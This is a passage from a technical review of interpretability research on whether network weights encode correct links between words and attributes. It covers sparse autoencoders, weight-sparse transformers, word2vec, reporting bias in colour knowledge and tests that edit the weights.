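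Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Spelling determines which words start with S, so in this case one can say that sparsity made a unit less correct.

Absorption also limits what one can learn from comparing weights. In a toy model with four known features, the incomplete unit's decoder direction matched the true feature perfectly. The fault was in the encoder, so cosines between decoder directions and true features would not reveal it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured a more extreme version of the problem, also with known features. In a well-trained autoencoder, 9% of the features that had a matching direction with a cosine of at least 0.90 were matched to a unit that was never active when the feature was present. In a degraded autoencoder, the figure was as high as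 77%. The grid-world agent cannot fail in this way because it scores each cell with the same cosines that appear in the heatmap.

### Correlated features

Two features can also become mixed when they are only correlated. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a single-unit autoencoder on data with two known features. The unit learned one feature correctly when the two were independent. When they were positively correlated, it mixed in some of the other, because partly reconstructing both gave a smaller error than perfectly reconstructing one. Raising the L1 coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the mixture.

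A stronger penalty did not help with negatively correlated features. The unit learned a negative amount of the second feature, and since this did not make the unit more active, the penalty did not discourage it. In the grid world, by contrast, the penalty applies to the absolute value of each cosine, so it also pushes a negative link between "key" and blue towards zero. A stronger penalty also did not help when one feature occurred only with the other. When the autoencoder had a unit for each feature, it learned both correctly in the two cases where the features were merely correlated.

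The strength of the penalty is hard to set. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), autoencoders mix correlated features if they have too few or too many active units, and most autoencoders in use have too few.

Recent tests with more features have been discouraging. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) placed 256 known features in 64 dimensions and made some of them occur only when a partner did. For two such features, theory predicts that the best solution merges them. In 3,500 training runs with an L1 penalty, no autoencoder recovered all the features, and none had a unit that met the definition of a merged pair. In the 200 runs that followed the planned procedure exactly, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but the share of units active at a time was 10 to 28 times the share of true features active at a time.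 The typical feature's best match had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7.

The main cause is more likely crowding than correlation, since the results were about as bad when no features were paired. About eight features were active at a time in 64 dimensions, compared with at most two in 50 dimensions in the hedging experiments. Doubling the number of units to 512 raised the share of recovered features only from 0.1% to 3.6%.

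Small differences in an autoencoder's design can greatly change how many features it recovers. In the simplest test by Korznikov and colleagues, an autoencoder that kept a fixed number of units active for each input recovered 99.9% of 3,200 known features. A similar autoencoder that fixed only the average number of active units across a batch recovered three.

The best opposing evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units on two large models that convert texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in the autoencoders with 4,096 units had a match in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method. A general feature sometimes disappeared at one size and reappeared at a larger one, so absorption may be partly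 a problem of medium-sized autoencoders.

As in the grid world, a feature that recurs could still be a confound. Peng and colleagues' tests on hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species are more informative about correctness, because people know which places contain which others. At every level of all three hierarchies, one of the two largest sizes recovered the features best.

### Weight-sparse transformers

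Most language models are already trained with weight decay, but this penalizes squared weights and tends to preserve confounded links. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows this with an autoencoder that compresses lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The vocabulary has 10,000 words, and the correct table would link each word only to itself. But the network also used "December" to help reconstruct "Christmas", and such links were more common with weight decay. They reduce the penalty because giving every word its own direction requires squared weights that add up to about 10,000, while sharing 1,000 directions among correlated words requires only about 1,000. This fits the regression result that a squared penalty splits a coefficient between an attribute and its confound.

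In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while limiting the number of non-zero weights. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the others to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Unlike an L1 penalty, this method does not shrink the remaining weights.

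To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, the part of the network that can do the task when every other component is frozen at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the string.

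For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes its predictions worse. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the leading ones. In a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes the benefit of weight sparsity as certainty that the connections contain no interference weights.

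For a model of Python code, calling a circuit "correct" can only mean that it describes what the model does, because there is no truth table to check it against. Gao and colleagues have some good evidence that their circuits are correct in this sense. Deleting a circuit's components badly damaged performance on the task. They also used one circuit to predict an error. The model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging over the preceding text, so a very long list should cause an error, and it did.

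The search for a small circuit can introduce its own errors. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and then tested whether those circuits were faithful. In one task, the model completes sentences like "when Leo was late, Mia called" with a pronoun that matches the first name, in this case "him". Every sentence used in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second.

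This correlation is confounded, as in a training set where every box is blue. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have relied largely on the first name. Drori repeated the search 100 times, and 77 runs found a circuit that performed well on the original sentences. Many of these circuits were small and readable but gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the genders matched, so they followed a rule that the model didn't use.

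Drori also found a circuit of about 30 components for a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow a male name and "when" a female one. The ordinary pronoun task needed about ten components. Drori blames the search, not the sparse training, and the results leave open whether a better search would find small, faithful circuits.

Examining weights individually avoids the search. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. The rule was reliable for 15% of the non-zero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues. In a pair of models with the same architecture, it was reliable for 9.6% of the non-zero weights in the sparse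 model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity thus made individual weights easier to describe, although most still had no reliable short description. The test does not check whether a weight connects the right things, so a weight that linked "box" to blue would pass if it had a consistent effect.

### Sparse attention

Gao and colleagues' method requires training a new model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from existing models and made only their attention sparse. In a transformer, each attention head compares a query vector from one position in the text with key vectors from other positions to determine how much to read from each. Draye and colleagues added a gate to each connection between positions. The gate opens with probability σ(q·k), where *q* is the query and *k* the key. They then trained the models further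 to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target.

The procedure automatically strengthens the sparsity penalty when the loss is below the target and weakens it when the loss is above. This sets λ without consulting a truth table, but the standard is still accurate prediction, which a model can achieve by relying on a confound that helps it predict.

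| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Original prediction loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, so this kind of sparsity reduces capability far less than removing weights does, but it also leaves much more of the model dense. The researchers needed 9 attention heads in the sparse version of GPT-2, and 61 in the original, to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer when copying a sequence of letters.

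Draye and colleagues also traced how features in GPT-2 influence one another through attention. Across ten such analyses, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs, and 3.4 times fewer heads, to account for 90% of the influence. A large reduction is unsurprising because the training minimised the number of open connections, and a closed connection has no influence. The reduction makes the model much easier to study, but it doesn't show that the remaining connections are more correct, and there was no truth table to check them against. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

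Their experiment that comes closest to having a known answer uses a toy transformer that adds two-digit numbers. The sparse version first attends to the digits it has to add and then to the carried digit, if there is one, much as a person would. The ordinary version spreads its attention over the whole sum. Both versions add correctly, and there is more than one way to add, so the sparse version's method is easier to recognise but not more correct.

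The 16.1-fold figure also depends on cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and describe a model's computations as links between features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a toy model with a known circuit and found that they can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output. In Draye and colleagues' main example, "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model appear to carry information directly from "large" to the answer "small". This apparent direct step could be the same kind of error, so it needs to be checked with another method.

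## Models trained only on text

A model trained only on text has no attribute embeddings to compare with its word embeddings. A researcher checking its weights must instead fill the attribute columns with other words, or with data from outside the model such as colour measurements or people's ratings.

Other words are the easier choice because a language model already has two vectors for each of them. It has an input embedding for every token it can read and an output vector for every token it can predict. Multiplying the two sets of vectors gives a word-by-word table, in which one can look up the entry for "banana" and "yellow".

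### A small transformer with a known table

In a toy language, text alone can specify which statements are true and which are false. In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland (2025) trained a very small transformer on 92 sentences such as "robin can fly" and "robin has wings". Each sentence combines one of eight plants and animals, one of four relations such as "can" or "has", and one of 36 completions. People chose all the sentences, so every link the model should learn is known in advance.

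The model reads the item and the relation, then predicts the completion. It has a single attention head, and its computation is close to

output = softmax( U · norm( ½ · O V E x_item + E x_relation ) )

Here x_item and x_relation select the two words, and E contains the input embeddings. The attention head uses the matrices V and O to pass information from one position to another, and U contains the output vectors. The factor of ½ is there because the head gives about half its attention to each word. "Norm" rescales the vector, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

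The relation reaches the output through two matrices, U E, and the item through four, U O V E. These two products are the transformer's counterpart of the grid world's embedding product. Multiplying the item embeddings directly by the output vectors would leave out V and O, through which the item affects the output.

Some made-up scores for "robin can" show how the pathways combine, leaving aside the rescaling step:

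| Completion | Score from "can" (short pathway) | Score from "robin" (long pathway) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| fly | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| swim | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| feathers | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| roots | −2 | −2 | −4 |

If these were the only four completions, the softmax would give "fly" 96% of the probability. Adding scores before a softmax has the same effect as multiplying factors after it, so a completion has to suit both words to be likely, much as a cell in the grid world has to have the right colour and the right shape.

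The short pathway learns first. Using the relation alone, the model can rule out completions of the wrong kind, such as "feathers" after "can". At that stage it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely completions. The long pathway then adds information about the item, which reduces the number to about three. The number can't go lower because "robin can" has three correct completions in the data and nothing indicates which comes next.

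### How the table's structure predicts what the model learns

Jones and McClelland analyzed the table of items and completions using singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into independent patterns and gives each a strength. They could use the result to predict the order in which the model learned to distinguish between items.

A smaller, made-up table lists an oak, a pine, a robin and a canary. All four grow, the trees have roots, and the birds move. Each also has one property of its own: the oak has leaves, the pine has needles, the robin is red and the canary is yellow. The decomposition gives four patterns.

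| Pattern | Strength in the data | Time to learn half of it |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.05τ |
| Plants against animals | 1.73 | 1.49τ |
| Oak against pine | 1.00 | 2.30τ |
| Robin against canary | 1.00 | 2.30τ |

The times come from an equation that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived for simpler networks without non-linear steps. A pattern of strength *s* in the data has, after training for time *t*, the strength

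a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) · e^(−2st/τ))

in the network, where a₀ is its strength at the start (0.01 in the table) and τ depends on the learning rate. Strong patterns emerge early and quickly, weak ones late and slowly. The equation doesn't strictly apply to a transformer, but Jones and McClelland found the same ordering in theirs. It separated plants from animals first, then trees from flowers, and finally the oak from the pine.

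This order can produce a false link that later disappears. When the network in the made-up example has learned only the first two patterns, it links "leaves" to the oak and the pine at 0.5 each. The third pattern raises the oak's link to 1 and lowers the pine's to 0. In Jones and McClelland's data, the pine is the only plant without leaves, and their model's probability for "leaves" after "pine has" first rose and then fell. Anyone reading the table midway through training would have found a confounded correlation. Large models probably stop training before they have learned every rare distinction in their text, so some false links may remain in their weights.

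Most of these results concern the model's outputs. Jones and McClelland applied the decomposition to its predictions and did not score the two products of weights against the truth table. They did compare weights in one test, by measuring how similar the eight item embeddings were to one another. These similarities had an average correlation of 0.73 with those for the same words in ten large language models. Eight items give only 28 pairs, so this result is suggestive at best.

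Reading the pathways of a large model is much harder. The toy model's attention hardly needs to change because each sentence has just one item, but in ordinary text a model has to select which earlier words to use, so the long pathway depends on the input as well as the weights. A large model also has far more pathways. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and information can pass through any one head in a layer or skip them all. That makes 13¹², or about 23 trillion, pathways, not counting the feed-forward networks between the attention layers.

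### What embedding products encode in real text

Every sentence in the toy language is true, so a model that learns the text also learns the facts. Ordinary text is different, and the difference is easy to see in word2vec, a method for learning word vectors that predates transformers. Word2vec has no layers between its two sets of vectors. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) worked out what the products of vectors from the two sets converge to.

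The version they studied gives each word two vectors, one for its role as a word and one for its role as context (a neighbour of other words). Training uses real pairs of neighbouring words from the text. For each real pair, it adds *k* fake pairs that combine the same word with a random context. The network estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(w · c), the sigmoid of the dot product of the two vectors.

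Suppose a particular pair turns up A times as a real pair and B times as a fake one. The best estimate is then A/(A + B), and the sigmoid gives this value when w · c = log(A/B). A is the number of times the pair occurs in the text, #(w,c). B is on average k · #(w) · #(c) / |D|, where #(w) and #(c) count the pairs that contain the word and the context, and |D| is the total number of pairs. Substituting these gives

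w · c = log( #(w,c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c)) ) − log k

The first term is the *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI. It is the logarithm of how many times more often the two words occur together than they would by chance.

Suppose a text has 1,000,000 pairs, of which 1,000 have "banana" as the word. If "green", "yellow" and "purple" each occur 5,000 times as context, chance alone would put each of them next to "banana" five times. With k = 5 and natural logarithms, log k is 1.61.

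| Context | Times next to "banana" | PMI | Dot product with "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | 108 | 3.07 | 1.46 |
| yellow | 25 | 1.61 | 0.00 |
| purple | 5 | 0.00 | −1.61 |

The entry for "yellow" is zero even though the word occurs next to "banana" five times as often as chance would predict. A zero in this table means that the pair is exactly *k* times as common as chance, where *k* (here five) is a setting the researcher chose, whereas a zero in the grid world means no relation. Only differences between entries in the table are informative, and they reflect how often people write the words near each other.

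The formula is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce every entry independently. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. The training objective was 6–7% away from its optimum with 1,000 dimensions, and 39% away with 100 dimensions and k = 5. Training weights errors on common pairs more heavily, so the network fits those pairs best.

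The formula also applies only to the product of a word vector and a context vector. Most users of word2vec discard the context vectors and compare word vectors with one another. Two word vectors are close when their words occur near similar neighbours, as "red" and "blue" do, so a high cosine is not evidence that one word names a property of the other.

### What people say and what is so

The counts for "green" and "yellow" in the example have a realistic ratio. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2021) reports that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. People rarely mention that a banana is yellow because the reader already knows. This tendency to leave out the obvious is called *reporting bias*.

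The banana row accurately records the text, because the network has learned exactly what its training rewarded, but a researcher who scored it against the colours of real bananas would mark it wrong. Neither a better method of reading the weights nor more text of the same kind would fix this mismatch. A sparsity penalty might make it worse, since "green" has the strongest link and the link to "yellow" would disappear first.

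To measure bias in how text reports colour, Paik and colleagues asked people how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, and compared their answers with counts from books. In the books, a colour word came before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. They then asked 14 text-only models to complete sentences about the objects' colours. The models' answers had a correlation of about 0.63 with the book counts and only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's judgments.

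Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone. That now looks too strong. The models they tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with models of up to 540 billion. On objects with one typical colour, the share of correct answers was as follows:

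| Source of the answer | Correct colour |
|---|---|
| Counts from books | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa (335 million parameters) | 42.9% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 82.3% |
| PaLM, largest version | 80.8% |

The prompts for GPT-3 and PaLM included five worked examples. As model size increased, the models' agreement with people kept rising, while their agreement with the book counts levelled off or fell.

One possible explanation is that the facts are in the text, but not in neighbouring words. A passage about ripening might never use the phrase "yellow banana" but still make it clear that bananas turn yellow. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may make better use of longer passages like this. They also suggest that the models may have learned what "most" implies in a question about most bananas, since writers seldom use "most" with an unusual colour.

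Both studies mainly measured models' answers, so neither establishes where a model stores the colour of bananas. If a large model combines evidence from long passages, that knowledge may lie in its later layers, and a table of embedding products could favour "green" even though the model correctly answers "yellow". An error in the table is therefore weak evidence that a large text-only model has the fact wrong.

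### Attributes made from other words

A single word's vector is often a poor measure of an attribute because it reflects everything about how people use the word. In *Semantic Projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) instead used the difference between the vectors for two opposites. To place animals on a scale of size, they subtracted the vector for "small" from the vector for "large", then took the dot product of the result with each animal's vector.

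The subtraction removes what the two opposites have in common. Suppose "large" is (5, 2), "small" is (5, −2), "horse" is (3, 1) and "mouse" is (3, −1.5). The dot product with "large" is 17 for the horse and 12 for the mouse, so both animals seem to match the word. Subtracting "small" from "large" leaves (0, 4), and the dot product with that difference is 4 for the horse and −6 for the mouse.

Grand and colleagues used GloVe, another method that learns one fixed vector per word, so they were reading learned weights directly. They compared the scores with people's ratings of categories such as animals, sports and cities on features such as size, danger and intelligence. The scores recovered people's judgments for many of these combinations. Dolphins and alligators, for instance, are similar in size but differ in danger, and a single cosine similarity between the two words could not represent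 both facts.

The choice of opposites matters a good deal. For each feature, the researchers averaged nine differences, such as "huge" minus "tiny" and "big" minus "little". A typical difference had a cosine of only 0.53 with the average of the other eight. Keeping only the pair that best matched the ratings would spoil the test, just as tuning a sparsity penalty on the truth table would. Subtraction also does not correct for reporting bias. If the text links bananas more strongly to green than to yellow, subtracting one colour from the other will still place bananas closer to green.

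### Fitting a map to outside data

Outside data can replace words in the attribute columns altogether. A colour, for example, has three coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. For objects, researchers can use feature norms, which record the properties that people list for an object, such as that a rose is red and smells sweet. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) used such norms to test models trained on text, images or both.

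The model's vectors and the outside data have different dimensions, so researchers can't take dot products between them. Instead, they fit a map, often linear, that predicts the outside data from the vectors. The numbers in this map come from the fitting, not from the model's training, so the map can reveal information about colour that the model, unlike the grid-world agent, may not use.

A good fit means little if the vectors have more dimensions than there are words to fit. The large version of BERT uses vectors of 1,024 numbers, so with 18 colour words, a linear map could send almost any 18 vectors, even random ones, exactly to the right colours. Researchers can address this by fitting the map on some words and testing it on others. If a map fitted without "orange" places that word between red and yellow, which would happen only by chance with random vectors, the vectors must reflect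 something about how colours are related.

The best-known study of this kind is *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, in which Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used 330 colour samples named by 51 people. They took activations for the colour words from BERT and two similar models, and represented each sample by the weighted average of the activations for the names people had given it. They then fitted a linear map, with an L1 penalty, from these averages to the CIELAB coordinates. Their score was the variance explained with the real colours minus the variance explained with shuffled ones. When the colour words appeared in identical sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA scored between 0.76 and 0.78.

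These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Abdou and colleagues held out colour samples rather than words. When the test included a sample that people call "red", the map had usually already been fitted to other samples with the same name. Random vectors for the 18 words could also do well, as long as the map learned the average colour for each name. Shuffling the colours doesn't rule this out, because it also breaks up the groups of samples that share a name. Vectors made from simple co-occurrence counts scored 0.70 to 0.72, and the narrow gap between methods is consistent with this possibility.

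Their other test needs no fitted map. They calculated how similar each pair of the 18 words was in the model and how similar the colours they name were in CIELAB, and correlated the two. Given the identical sentences, BERT's best layer reached a modest correlation of 0.24, and the correlations were no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours. FastText, which stores fixed word vectors, reached 0.23, so learned weights did about as well on this test as activations.

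Paik and colleagues fitted a small network to predict people's colour judgments from the models' activations for up to 311 objects, then tested it on objects not used in the fitting. Its predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.54 for GPT-2 and 0.55 for RoBERTa, higher than when the models answered directly. The correlation was 0.64 for CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. The text-only models' activations may contain colour information that is missing from their answers, though part of the gain could come from the fitted network learning which colours are common among objects.

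The outside data can also be another network's vectors. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024) compared four families of language models with three types of vision model. They found that the language models' representations partly converged on the structure of the vision models' representations. The degree of convergence depended on several factors, including how common a word was and how many meanings it had.

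### Teaching the pairing in a prompt

Researchers can use a prompt instead of a fitted map. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) prompted language models with small text grids of zeros containing a single 1, each paired with the word for the 1's position. For instance, they showed a model examples of "north" and "east", then tested it on "south" and "west". For colours, they paired each name with its red, green and blue values.

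GPT-3 might have memorised such pairs from web pages, which often list colour codes. The researchers therefore rotated the worlds, so that "north" might mean right and "east" down. This changes every pairing but preserves the relations between the words. As a control, they also assigned the names at random, which destroys the relations too. The table shows GPT-3's accuracy on words that were not in the examples.

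| | Original world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among the possible words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms such as "left" | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Compass directions | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Colours | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

GPT-3 did almost equally well in the original and rotated worlds, so memorised pairs can't explain much of its success. It was still wrong most of the time, and the scoring was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The GPT-2 models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, did little better than guessing on the two kinds of direction words.

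Patel and Pavlick measured the model's answers and did not examine its weights. However, the weights stay the same when the researchers rotate the world, so no fixed entry for "north" could be right in both versions. The model seems to get the relations between the words from its weights and the link to the grid from the prompt. Spilsbury and Ilin's later agent, which had to work out shuffled codes in every episode, also formed its pairings only in its activations. Searching the weights for fixed pairings would miss this ability in both cases. Section 8 discusses whether a matching structure of relations is enough for reference.

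### Comparing answers with people's ratings

Colour and direction are small, tidy domains. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) covered much more of the vocabulary in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words and compared the answers with ratings from thousands of people. Six of the 18 scales concerned particular senses, such as smell and touch, and five concerned actions with parts of the body. The other seven covered other properties, such as how pleasant or concrete something is.

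For each model and scale, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table counts the cases where they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Scales | Text-only models (GPT-3.5 and PaLM) | Models also trained on images (GPT-4 and Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor | 6 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Sensory | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
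| Motor | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The text-only models fell short of human agreement on every sensory and motor scale, though their ratings still reflected some knowledge of these features. Even for hand and arm actions, GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.66, compared with 0.93 for pleasantness.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor motor results, but the ratings can't distinguish between them. Motor knowledge may depend on having a body, or writers may describe movements less often, which would be another case of reporting bias.

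The role of images is also uncertain. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales closely related to vision, and the strength of this relation accounted for 70% of the variation in its gains. But the two models differ in many undisclosed ways, and the figure was only 26% in the same comparison between Gemini and PaLM. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4. This weakens the case that images explain the gains.

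These ratings come from models available in 2023 and early 2024, which were asked a slightly different question from the one people had answered. When asked how strongly they experienced something by smell, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly human beings experience it instead. The ratings therefore measure how well a model predicts people's answers.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on abstract nouns such as "justice". In one experiment, they had a model list four properties or situations associated with each of 293 nouns. They sorted the responses into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and verbal association. For each category, they correlated its share of the model's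 responses to each noun with its share of people's responses to the same noun.

No model had an average correlation above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models produced too many verbal associations and too few internal states. They resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better.

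When the researchers instead asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, emotion and morality, the best model reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models did better on this task. The contrast suggests that the models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do when listing properties freely. A low score on the first task is therefore poor evidence that a link is missing from the weights.

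Chlapanis and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for the knowledge in the activations of two Gemma 3 models. For most scales, the strength of the best-matching feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Picking the best of many features inflates these correlations, but not nearly enough to explain them. Among 10,000 features unrelated to the ratings, the best correlation across 751 nouns would be only about 0.15.

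Artificially raising the activity of one matching feature per group of scales made the smaller Gemma model list more properties of the corresponding kind. The share of social properties rose by 14.7 percentage points, and the share of sensory and motor properties by about 5. However, the features were not specific to their scales, and some also responded to words outside the category.

Chlapanis and colleagues doubt that more text or larger models will close the gap in the property lists. Their experiments can't isolate the effect of training on text, because many of the models, including both Gemma models, also accept images.

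## Checking a reading of the weights against what the model does

A network can store a correct table of words and attributes without using it (section 1). It can also handle words correctly when the table computed from its embeddings is jumbled.

Neither problem is likely with the grid-world agent, because its goal finder contains little besides the table. Most networks have many more parts, and a study of bracket languages shows that inspecting a single part can be misleading.

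### Different weights for the same task

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets. "[()]" is a valid string, but "([)]" is not, because the bracket opened last must close first. A programmer would normally solve this with a stack, a pile with the most recently opened bracket on top. A transformer could imitate a stack if its attention always pointed to the last bracket still open, and earlier researchers had found such attention patterns.

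Wen and colleagues used two types of bracket, nested up to four deep, in strings of fewer than 28 brackets. Every model chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of the attention patterns did not look like a stack. The patterns also differed between models that had the same design but different random starts. On one test string, the average distance between two models' patterns was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for those without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns.

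Many different attention patterns work because a matched pair of brackets doesn't affect what comes next, so the network only has to make the pair's contributions cancel. If the outer bracket in "[()" contributes the vector *p*, the inner opening bracket *q* and its partner −*q*, then with equal attention to all three the sum is *p* + *q* − *q* = *p*. Later layers can use *p* to determine that "[" is still open. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with completely uniform attention can generate bracket strings of any length. The models they trained with uniform attention were more than 99% accurate, even though a heatmap of that attention would contain no information about the brackets.

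On new strings of 400 to 500 brackets, models were more accurate if their matched pairs came closer to cancelling, and training that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy. Whether a pair cancels depends on several weight matrices together, so inspecting any single matrix would not reveal it.

Tidy patterns can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy bracket strings, which it did with over 90% accuracy. Its attention seemed to pick out closing brackets, which doesn't help with copying. The network could copy without attention, because a transformer also has connections that carry each token's vector past the attention step.

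Wen and colleagues also proved that setting some weights to zero in a large enough random transformer can almost certainly produce two networks that do different things but are identical in any one chosen weight matrix. Nobody could tell the two apart by inspecting that matrix alone. The proof shows only that such pairs exist, not that ordinary training produces them, and they say that their results do not count against studying how a network's parts work together.

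Restricting the first layer to supplying only the type and depth of each bracket made the models much more alike, with the average distance between attention patterns falling from over 2 to 0.24. The grid-world agent's design is even more restrictive, which may help explain why its table varied so little.

### Grounding without an informative table

Some language models have input embeddings that carry no information about meaning. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) describes small transformers whose input embeddings came from images of written characters and stayed fixed during training. Structure related to meaning still developed in the later layers.

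Huang (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, went further and gave every token a new random vector for each text. A token keeps its vector throughout one text, so the model has to identify each token from how often it recurs and what surrounds it. Given English in a substitution cipher, the model inferred the real tokens with high accuracy. Such a model has no fixed embedding of "red" for a researcher to find.

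### Held-out combinations

A researcher can test a reading of the weights by using it to predict behaviour before running the model. The researcher calculates from the finished table how well the agent should do on each held-out combination.

If the table is clean and the agent uses it, the agent should do as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, as the grid-world agent did. If the table has faults, the agent should fail on the combinations they affect. With a cosine of −0.5 between "key" and blue, for example, it should have trouble with blue keys but not yellow ones. An average over all the held-out combinations could hide this, so it is better to report the result for each combination separately.

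Success on this test doesn't show that the agent used the table. The Transformer that Spilsbury and Ilin tested also found many held-out objects, although it could mix information about all the words and attributes.

### Editing one entry

A more specific test is to change one entry of the cosine table and predict the resulting error. Suppose the cosine table is perfect, α = 10 and β = −5 (the made-up values from section 2), and the instruction is "go to the red box". We then overwrite the cosine between "box" and blue with 1. The table below gives the scores before and after this edit, and after separately swapping the embeddings of "red" and "blue".

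| Object in the cell | Original | "box"–blue set to 1 | "red" and "blue" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red box | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Blue box | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Red ball | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |
| Blue ball | 0.00004 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

After the edit, the blue box scores as high as the red one. The agent should make mistakes only when the instruction asks for a box of another colour and the room contains a blue box. It should follow instructions about balls and keys as before. If its behaviour doesn't change, the agent does not depend on that entry. If it also makes mistakes on instructions about keys, the reading is incomplete.

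Editing the word's embedding instead of the cosine also changes a second entry. If the attribute vectors are at right angles, turning the vector for "box" towards blue also turns it away from the shape. With cosines of 0.8 for the shape and 0.6 for blue, the red box would score 0.95 and the blue box 0.70. The prediction is still exact if it includes both changes.

Researchers should choose the edit and predict the resulting error in advance. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warned that changing a model's behaviour by editing a component does not show that the component was necessary for that behaviour, or the best place to edit. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested attention heads that researchers had identified because they seemed to hold a model's representation of truthfulness. When the best edits were found by search, edits to 16 randomly chosen heads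 often steered the model's answers just as well. A search can find an edit that produces a desired effect almost anywhere, but it is much harder to get the right errors, and no others, from an edit chosen beforehand.

### Swapping two words

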